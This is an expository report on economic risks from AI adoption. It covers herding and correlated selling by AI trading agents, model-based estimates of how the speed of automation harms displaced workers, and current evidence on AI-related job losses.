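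The simulated agents trade 20 large American stocks, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent forms opinions about which stocks to buy, and many also follow automatic safety rules. Half of them cut a client's investments when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve the investments after a 15% loss.

Kohli measured how much the agents themselves lowered the market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. They lowered it by 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Fifteen times as much adoption thus made the falls about 3.5 times as large, whereas in Meng and Chen's model the damage accelerates as adoption rises. The difference comes largely from Kohli's assumption, based on research on large orders, that an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

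Spreading the agents evenly over ten AI providers changed these falls by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Giving the agents different settings for their safety rules reduced the falls by 52%. Adding slower selling and a temporary cap on the agents' trading brought the reduction to 63%.

Using different providers helped so little because an agent that dislikes one share usually sells it to buy another. Shared opinions therefore move individual shares but have little effect on the overall market, while the safety rules make agents sell everything at once. Meng and Chen's model has only one asset, so a shared opinion can only lead investors to buy or sell the entire market. This may explain why they find a large benefit from diversity, with the multiplier dropping from 1.52 to 1.08 when signal correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

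Variety among providers did help when one provider's model went wrong. A false, pessimistic signal to one provider's agents lowered share prices by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the market for AI advice, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. This is the correlated failure described in the previous section, and using different models is a sensible defence against it.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The 2020 crash, a fall of about 40% in these stocks, became 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the 2008 crisis, prices bottomed out slightly higher than they did without the agents, because the agents had sold early and started buying back before the low. The danger therefore seems greatest in fast crashes like the one in 2020.

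In both models, everyday price movements give little warning of a crash. In Kohli's model, annual volatility was 19.5% without AI agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Meng and Chen predict that ordinary trading will become calmer while crashes get worse.

Kohli's results depend on a simulation, since AI agents don't yet manage savings on this scale. The simulated agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out investors who trade against them. Such investors might limit a fall in prices by buying cheap shares, or deepen it by selling before the agents do.

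### Do language models follow the crowd?

Experiments with real language models give some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, had language models repeat a classic experiment on herding. Participants take turns trading an asset of unknown value. Each gets a private clue and can see what earlier participants did. An *information cascade* occurs when participants ignore their own clues and follow the crowd.

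*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the finance professionals in the original experiment. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

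Hansen and Lee could also induce models to herd when following the crowd was profitable. But the models then missed most of these opportunities and more often followed the crowd when it wasn't profitable. Hansen and Lee also found that the models had inherited some human biases.

Other experiments with whole markets have produced less consistent results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed close to the asset's underlying value, without the booms and busts common among human participants. Yet the models ended up with more similar amounts of money than people do, which suggests that their strategies varied less. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language models show many of the patterns found in research on human investors, and act on their expectations more directly than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found behaviour so varied that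 it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

Herding also depends on the models' prompts. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes one study in which models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them, and another in which similar prompts led to correlated trading.

Hansen and Lee's result is good evidence that language models are less likely than people to imitate others, but it doesn't rule out simultaneous selling. Each participant in the experiment receives a separate clue, so those who trust their own clues act differently from one another. AI systems that interpret the same news in the same way effectively share one clue, so when it is misleading, they all make the same mistake without copying each other.

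Real models do seem to interpret the news similarly. Kohli cites research in which two leading models' assessments of market sentiment had a correlation of 0.78. In the same research, language models' forecasts extrapolated recent price trends about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. Investors who expect a falling price to keep falling will tend to sell during a crash.

The most important gaps in the evidence concern market stress and live trading. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress. None of the studies in the survey applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents that trade in live markets.

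### What financial authorities warn of

Several financial authorities took AI herding seriously before much of this research appeared. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published a report on AI in November 2024. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) lists, among the concerns of the FSB and other international bodies, correlated behaviour by AI systems at different institutions and reliance on a few outside suppliers.

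In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to "herding behavior and the concentration of risk" (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). In April the Bank of England said that AI could cause correlated behaviour (GlobalCapital, *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*, 2025). Both warnings are about adoption, since existing models could cause the problem if enough institutions used them.

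The main warnings in 2026 were about a different danger, that investors have crowded into AI companies, which they could do without using any AI themselves. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, questioned in its June annual report whether the boom in AI investment could last. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) lists this doubt alongside growing financial vulnerabilities, and its *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* adds that AI companies and their suppliers increasingly rely on borrowed money.

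In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's press release (2026), the most immediate concern is that frontier models could increase cyber risk. That risk is driven by capability, because a more capable model could help an attacker break into a bank that uses no AI. The release does not mention herding by AI systems.

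Bailey also warned about the growing use of borrowed money to buy shares at a time of high prices and optimism about AI. This borrowing could make herding worse, whether people or machines start it. Investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell when prices fall, even if their AI systems recommend waiting.

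## Why the speed of adoption matters for displaced workers

Share prices can recover within an hour of a crash, but someone who loses a job may need years to find another that pays as well. *Displacement* means that workers lose jobs or tasks because AI does the work instead. The same amount of displacement can do more harm if it happens quickly, because people who need to retrain form a backlog, like the control systems that waited for safety inspectors in the earlier example. Debates about displacement usually concern the eventual total rather than the speed.

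### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, holds the final amount of automation fixed and varies only the speed. In this model, AI eventually does a share ī of all work, 35% in the main scenario, and a is the fraction of that share that firms have already automated. It follows an S-shaped curve,

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

where κ sets the speed. The number of workers displaced each year, as a share of the workforce, is therefore

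Φ = īκa(1 − a)

Displacement peaks at īκ/4, when adoption is halfway complete and a(1 − a) is ¼. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes ln 81/κ years, because a/(1 − a) grows at the rate κ and must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. The table compares two speeds of adoption.

| | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, κ | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
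| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Total displacement after the start, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |

Both paths start at 10% adoption and end with AI doing the same work, so the difference in the last row comes entirely from the speed of adoption.

The difference arises because the economy can retrain and re-employ only so many people at once. If U people are waiting, the number who succeed each year is

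M = Z(1 − e^(−ρ₀U/Z))

Here Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ₀ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets ρ₀ at 1.26 a year based on US training records, so finishing would take nine or ten months on average. In the main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce, equal to peak displacement on the slower path.

For a workforce of 100 million, the limit is about 2.6 million people a year. When a million people are waiting, about a million finish each year, and the average wait is roughly a year. The average wait rises to nearly four years when ten million are waiting, because only 2.6 million can finish each year.

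In the model, displaced workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for instance by claiming disability insurance or retiring early, and they take it if it is worth more to them than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because workers wait longer for their next wage. More retrained workers also enter the remaining occupations at once, which temporarily lowers wages there.

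Levy Yeyati took the 8% on the slower path from a January 2024 US survey of displaced workers and used it as an input to the model. The rise to 26% is the model's prediction. In a workforce of 100 million, the number who leave for good would rise from about 2.5 million to 8.2 million.

That prediction extrapolates a long way from small observed effects, because nobody has observed how people respond to a queue several years long. To estimate how strongly people respond to worse prospects, Levy Yeyati used research on Americans who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. About 9.3% of them left the labour force each month, and ten additional weeks of unemployment benefits lowered that share by half a percentage point. Levy Yeyati assumed that a quarter of this response is permanent.

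Each displaced worker also lengthens the wait for everyone else in the queue. At the peak of the slower path, one more displacement costs society the equivalent of 2.51 years of average earnings: 1.22 years from the worker's own transition and 1.29 from the effect on others in the queue. Five years later, the effect on others is 0.46 years. An employer who could wait those five years has no financial reason to consider that effect, so firms may automate at the worst time.

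### What the faster path gains

Faster adoption brings the benefits of AI sooner. If full adoption raises labour productivity 10% above its starting level, the economy reaches the halfway point, and about 4.4 percentage points of the gain, after 2.2 years on the faster path and 7.3 years on the slower one.

Levy Yeyati calculates that the total one-time increase in productivity must be at least 12.0% to outweigh the losses from hurried adoption and raise economic output, and at least 7.2% to raise welfare. The welfare threshold is lower because the model assumes that time outside work is worth 58% of the earnings people give up.

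Two scenarios based on OECD estimates put the gain from AI over ten years at 4.1% and 9.4%. With the higher figure, the faster path improves welfare but reduces output. With the lower one, it reduces both. If the economy could retrain twice as many people a year, the faster path would need a gain of only 3.4% to improve welfare and 5.5% to improve output, so it would improve welfare even with the lower estimate. The same speed of adoption could therefore harm one country but benefit another that had prepared to retrain more workers.

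The thresholds rise as retraining capacity shrinks, but only up to a point. The welfare threshold is 9.0% with half the main scenario's capacity and 7.6% with a sixth of it. When retraining is that scarce, many people give up even if adoption is slower, so faster adoption adds less harm.

### Layoffs that reduce every firm's sales

Levy Yeyati's model does not account for displaced workers spending less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that this lost spending can lead firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

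Suppose ten equal firms sell mainly to one another's workers. Each worker earns $50,000, and AI can do the same job for $30,000, so a firm saves $20,000 by replacing a worker. That worker finds other income worth a quarter of the old wage and so earns $37,500 less. If workers spend 80% of their income on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose $30,000 in sales.

The firm that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, $3,000, so it gains $17,000 overall. The other nine lose $27,000 between them. If all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $20,000 but loses $30,000 in sales, leaving each $10,000 worse off. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine automated would lose $27,000 in sales and save nothing. Every firm therefore does better by automating, whatever the others do, even if they all foresee the result.

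In general, with N firms, a saving of s per job and a total loss of sales of ℓ, a firm gains by automating a job if

s > ℓ/N

but the firms as a group gain only if

s > ℓ

A monopolist bears the whole loss, so the two conditions are the same and there is no trap. The gap between the two conditions is widest in markets with many competitors.

The full model adds a cost of integrating AI that rises as a firm automates more jobs. Firms then automate too much even when some automation benefits everyone. In one example with very many firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income on the firms' products. The firms automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profit.

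Better AI makes this worse. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm has a further reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. But when all the firms automate, none gains customers. This is an example of the interaction between capability and adoption described earlier.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. The table explains their results, using the ten firms where numbers help.

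| Policy | Effect on excess automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reduces it | Workers who recover more of their income cut their spending less |
| Profit shares for workers | Reduces it | Workers spend some of the profits on the firms' products, but not all |
| Agreements among firms | Unreliable | Each firm gains by breaking the agreement, and rivals cannot easily check |
| Universal basic income | None | People receive the same payment whether or not a firm automates |
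| Tax on profits | None | A 20% tax cuts the firm's gain from $17,000 to $13,600, so automating still pays |
| Tax on each automated job | Removes it | A tax of $27,000 equals the sales that rivals lose |

The tax on automated jobs would stop only some automation. A firm that saves $20,000 on a job would lose $10,000 by automating it, but a firm that saves $40,000 would still gain $10,000. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. As displaced workers recovered more of their income, the right tax would shrink.

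The table covers only the incentive to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that a basic income could still keep displaced workers out of poverty. They also acknowledge that a tax in one country might push automation abroad. The tax would require the government to measure how many jobs each firm has automated, which could be difficult when AI takes over part of a job and the employee keeps the rest.

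The model has only one period, so it captures the speed of adoption indirectly, through the share of income that displaced workers recover. A long wait for retraining would lower that share and further reduce sales. If adoption is slow enough for most displaced workers to find comparable work, the trap nearly disappears.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even when customers keep spending and nobody waits in a queue. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the fact that displaced workers lose income at first and recover part of it later. These workers want to borrow against their future pay, but banks seldom lend to people between jobs.

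A firm deciding when to automate compares present and future profits at the market interest rate. At 4%, it values $1,000 next year at about $960 now. A displaced worker who is behind on rent might prefer $700 now to $1,000 next year. Automation lowers such workers' income just when they value money most, and firms have no reason to take this into account. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that slowing automation can improve efficiency even if the government does not care about inequality.

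Their quantitative model is based on American wages since 1980. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. A tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The tax is temporary because the problem ends once workers have moved to other occupations.

The overall benefit is small. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Social welfare rises by 0.20%. In an earlier version, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on modeling choices.

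The government could compensate displaced workers instead. Making them as well off as the tax does would take about $19,000 per worker on average, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. The United States budgeted $551 million in 2022 for its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

Beraja and Zorzi studied the automation of routine work over several decades, but AI may spread faster. In their numerical experiments, slowing automation brought larger gains when the wage gap between automated and other occupations grew faster than it had historically. Many tax codes subsidise investment, so a government could slow automation by temporarily lowering those subsidies, and they don't conclude that it must impose a net tax on automation.

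The same reasoning applies to other economic shocks. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) calculates temporary taxes to soften the effects of Chinese imports and the automation of routine jobs. It also concludes that Colombia should have opened its economy to trade more gradually in 1990.

### Can retraining and new jobs keep up?

The case for slower adoption is weaker if a country can expand retraining quickly. When Levy Yeyati let retraining capacity grow by 5% a year, the welfare threshold fell only from 7.2% to 6.5%. One reason is that growth at that rate adds only about a quarter to capacity during the 4.4 years of the faster transition. An emergency programme might expand capacity much faster, but it would need instructors and course places at short notice.

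Nobody has measured capacity, which is a more basic problem. Levy Yeyati treats it as a scenario and assumes how congestion slows people down rather than estimating it. In the 2024 programme year, the main US training programme trained only 37,119 workers who had lost their jobs. This figure is a poor measure of total capacity, because many people find new work without a government course.

The results also depend on how much work AI will eventually do. The welfare threshold falls to 3.8% if AI's final share of the work is 25% instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if it is 45%. The model may overstate the loss from long waits, because its workers don't get closer to retirement while they are in the queue.

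New kinds of work could help displaced workers more than retraining for existing jobs. In Levy Yeyati's main model, automation doesn't make the occupations that absorb these workers any more productive. If AI created new tasks for people in those occupations, employers would want more workers, and wages would fall less when many arrived at once. Yet the welfare threshold stayed between 7.2% and 8.0% when Levy Yeyati made it easier for these occupations to absorb people, which suggests that the queue matters more than the fall in wages.

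New work matters even more in the layoff trap. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, each layoff would eventually increase every firm's sales. Firms would then automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that building data centres and energy infrastructure could create such jobs, and that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually. But they also cite research showing that displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting earnings losses. Both can be true, because the better-paid jobs may go to other people or come much later.

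### Lower prices and a government that responds

Lower prices weaken the argument about lost demand more than the name "trap" suggests. In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each firm produces as much with AI as it did with people, and prices fall until customers buy all of it. The firms lose revenue, but anyone who keeps a job can buy more with the same wage.

They measure the damage in wages and profits, without adjusting for what that money can buy. They acknowledge that this understates the benefit to consumers when AI raises output. The claim that both workers and owners lose therefore holds in money terms, but people could still consume as much as before, or more.

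Owners might also spend their extra profits, but in the ten-firm example they would have to spend $30,000 on the firms' products for every $20,000 saved to make up for the lost sales. Their extra profits would not cover that, so their spending could reduce the loss of sales but not eliminate it.

Production itself can fall only if something prevents wages, prices and interest rates from adjusting. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which wages adjust slowly and workers spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do. In its example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and potential output by 10%.

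The outcome depends on the central bank. If it holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, the loss of workers' spending causes a slump. Income from capital stays the same in the model, so total output must fall to 0.40/0.43 of its old level, a drop of about 7%. If the central bank acts to maintain full employment, output gradually rises by 10%, and workers consume less at first but eventually more than before.

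Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so real wages must fall for a time to maintain full employment. If employers can't easily cut pay, real wages fall through higher prices, so the central bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and also support their incomes.

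They describe their numbers as highly speculative and do not predict a slump. The BIS credits the AI boom with supporting overall demand so far, which is good evidence against a current shortage of spending. But the boom includes heavy investment, which may slow once firms have built the computing capacity they want.

In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% and consumption falls, and shares in several software and finance companies dropped in response. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* objects that the scenario has no explicit economic model, considers such a slump unlikely, and argues that governments would know how to respond.

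Central banks can support spending, but they can't retrain an accountant as a nurse. Fornaro and Wolf's model has a single labour market in which any worker can do any remaining job, so full employment solves most of the problem. In Levy Yeyati's model, people leave the labour force because the route to another job is congested, and more spending would not by itself add training places. Neither model covers the political influence that workers may lose if employers no longer need them.

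Slower adoption would give people more time to change occupations. If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the queue for retraining may stay short without any tax. The danger is greatest if many firms automate within the same few years, because colleges, employers and governments would have to expand retraining while displaced workers were already waiting for it.

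## How much work AI has displaced so far

American employers have not yet automated jobs at anything like that pace. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, whereas analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but one month is weak evidence of a trend. In *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, Brown (2026) reports that monthly changes that year ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

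The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that about 178,000 people left the labour force in November and that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Displaced workers may be giving up, as some do in Levy Yeyati's model, but retirement or lower immigration could also explain the decline. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, considers the November figures a sign of strength and thinks employers are running out of people to hire. But hourly pay rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is odd if employers are competing for scarce workers.

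### Why announced layoffs are a poor measure

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

Goldman's total includes a job only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. An insurer with 500 claims clerks, 60 of whom leave each year, could stop replacing those who leave because AI can do the work. After three years it would have 320 clerks, but the total would not include the 180 lost jobs because nobody was laid off.

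The count of jobs lost to AI can also be too high. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, even if AI wasn't replacing the jobs.

Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to Challenger's figures. Business use of AI did not collapse in those five months, so the 97% drop probably reflects a few large announcements, or the reasons companies chose to give, more than a change in how much work AI took over.

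Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen by 319,000 relative to the broader construction trend since 2022. The difference between the two estimates, 111,000, is not the net number of jobs AI has created, because the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, not a headcount, and the work ends when the building is finished. Few graphic designers who lose work to AI can retrain quickly as electricians.

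In June, Goldman estimated from a model that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. It sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). In late October, Goldman said in a memo that the effects had also become visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

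### Young people whom firms didn't hire

The best-known evidence of displacement concerns people who were never hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or help with.

There was no sign of economy-wide displacement in the sample. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast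 as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for that, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The adjustment doesn't show which explanation is right.

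During the pandemic, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so nearly half of the fall only reversed the earlier rise.

The national evidence is also weaker. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 in a large census survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger firms, and some of the young people they didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones.

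### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Comparisons between occupations can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. The study compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

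They found no effect on earnings or hours by December 2024, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more than they otherwise would have.

Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates rule out a drop of more than about a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall decline of about 0.6 points.

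This is strong evidence against large early effects, but the records end before AI agents came into wide use. The comparison would also miss a hiring freeze at firms that expected AI to replace workers but had not yet adopted it.

A newer study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), did find an effect on hiring. It followed 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already stored their code on Microsoft's GitHub platform and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. A review was a convenient time to buy GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, which went on sale to companies in January 2023. The schedules predated Copilot, so it was close to random which firms had an early review and were therefore more likely to adopt it early.

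A year after their reviews, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. The review led only a minority of firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that their technical hiring fell by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones and the number of people who left didn't change.

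Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, although a finding that Copilot reduces hiring is not good publicity. The study can't show whether the junior engineers found work elsewhere.

The Danish and American results can be reconciled. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of the workforce at a firm with 8,000 employees, the average in the study. After two years the shortfall would be 1.6%, which is too small for the Danish estimates of total hours to rule out. If hiring stayed that low for ten years and people kept leaving at the same rate, the firm would be about 8% smaller without any layoffs.

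Raymond and Dillon also explain why earlier studies conflict. At least half of the drop in hiring of technical workers after 2022 had causes unrelated to AI, so studies that compare occupations can overstate AI's effect. Studies that compare firms can understate it, because the firms that adopted Copilot were already hiring faster.

Agents may have a larger effect than chatbots. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) examined 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed American companies. They inferred each company's exposure to agents from how its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hundreds of models. After Anthropic released an improved coding agent in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7% lower growth in advertisements over the next six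 months. There was no significant effect on advertisements for senior jobs.

Share prices are an indirect measure, because a company's shares may fall for reasons that would slow its hiring anyway. But the companies' job advertising had not differed significantly before the release, which makes that explanation less likely. Exposure to agents built on downloadable models predicted little, so the effect seems to depend on frontier capability as well as on use.

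*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in headcounts at these large companies up to 2025, though it warns that the effect may lag. Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. A study of 135 countries by the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, and the World Bank concludes that disruption may reach developing economies before the productivity gains do, but it measures which jobs AI could affect rather than actual job losses.

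### Why faster work has not meant fewer jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but AI has displaced far fewer jobs than it would have if ability at tasks led directly to displacement.

In software, much of the productivity gain from AI is lost before it reaches users. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads didn't rise to match.

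AI can speed up coding much more than it increases the number of releases, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 days of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes people 2.8 times as fast at writing code, the 36 days become 13 and the release takes 77 days, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only 56% more unless the other work also got faster. And if customers don't want more software, the extra releases are worth little.

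*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, International Monetary Fund, 2026) values the time that people currently save with AI at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. But a firm can't easily cut one job because 16 employees each save half an hour. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and AI created new work for some users, such as checking its output.

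This gap protects workers for now, but that may not last. If firms reorganise around AI agents, as factory owners eventually did around electricity, they might cut many jobs at once. Displacement could then speed up even if the models stopped improving.

### When displacement would be a catastrophe

Whether large job losses amount to a catastrophe depends on how many people go without comparable work at the same time, for how long, and what they live on meanwhile. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, but it fell below 7% by October, and government payments more than replaced the income households lost overall.

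Past shocks give some sense of scale. During the Great Depression, the collapse of spending and the banks put about a quarter of American workers out of a job. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports after the late 1990s, eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. In early industrial Britain, pay was a bigger problem than unemployment. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%.

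| | Scale | Speed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, United States | Unemployment rose from about 3% to 25% | Four years | Still above 14% in 1940, counting people on relief work |
| China shock, United States | Loss of just under 2% of all jobs | Twelve years | Employment in the worst-hit areas still depressed in 2019 |
| Early industrial Britain | Wages lagged far behind output | Sixty years | Wages grew faster than output per worker after 1840 |

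The Depression was a society-wide catastrophe. It also helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, so its worst consequences were political. The China shock devastated some factory towns, but it was not a national catastrophe, and most Americans gained from cheaper goods. It shows that displaced workers may not recover even when the wider economy does well.

Britain is the hardest case to classify. Power looms ruined the handloom weavers, whose numbers fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. But most people never faced a disastrous year, and their grandchildren were much richer. Whether two generations of meagre gains count as a catastrophe depends on how one weighs the people who lived through them against those who came later. Unemployment figures would have given little warning of this kind of harm.

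There is no agreed threshold for catastrophic displacement, but a reasonable one for the United States might be a tenth of the workforce, about 17 million people, going several years without comparable work or adequate support. Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs a month comes to 132,000 a year, about two thirds to four fifths of the average annual loss from the China shock. At that rate, displacing 17 million people would take about 130 years, even if none of them found other work. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about seven years.

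### Signs of faster displacement, and the forecasts

If the rate of displacement were doubling, it would still look unremarkable for the first few years. The clearest sign would be a rise in layoffs from AI-exposed occupations, since so far firms have mostly adjusted by hiring less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

A gap among experienced workers would be another sign, because they make up most of the workforce and find it harder to start again. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and older are affected most, with job searches about five weeks longer. If searches kept getting longer, that would suggest a growing backlog of job seekers.

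The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month. The dashboard could show within months whether the gap among young workers is widening faster or spreading to older ones. But it relies on ADP's records, so researchers would need government data to check whether smaller firms are hiring the people larger firms have turned away.

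Forecasts of job losses from AI vary widely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The upper figure would approach the level of the Great Depression. His forecast assumes that models keep improving quickly and that firms promptly use them to replace people. Unemployment did not rise to 10% in the first year and a half, but the forecast runs until 2030.

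Acemoglu predicted in 2025 that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about 4.6% of tasks in that time and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average, for a total gain of roughly 0.6% (0.046 × 0.14). Mass displacement would be unlikely with gains this small. But the forecast relies on estimates of what AI could do in the GPT-4 era, and today's agents could probably do a much larger share of tasks profitably.

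The answers from executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues fall between the two. More than 80% of their firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, but on average the executives expected AI to reduce it by 0.7% over the next three. Across the whole American workforce, that would mean losing more than a million jobs, at nearly three times the rate in Goldman's estimate. The executives were predicting changes at their own firms, so they could hardly account for jobs at companies that don't exist yet or for competitors that might put them out of business.

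## The argument that human influence could be lost gradually

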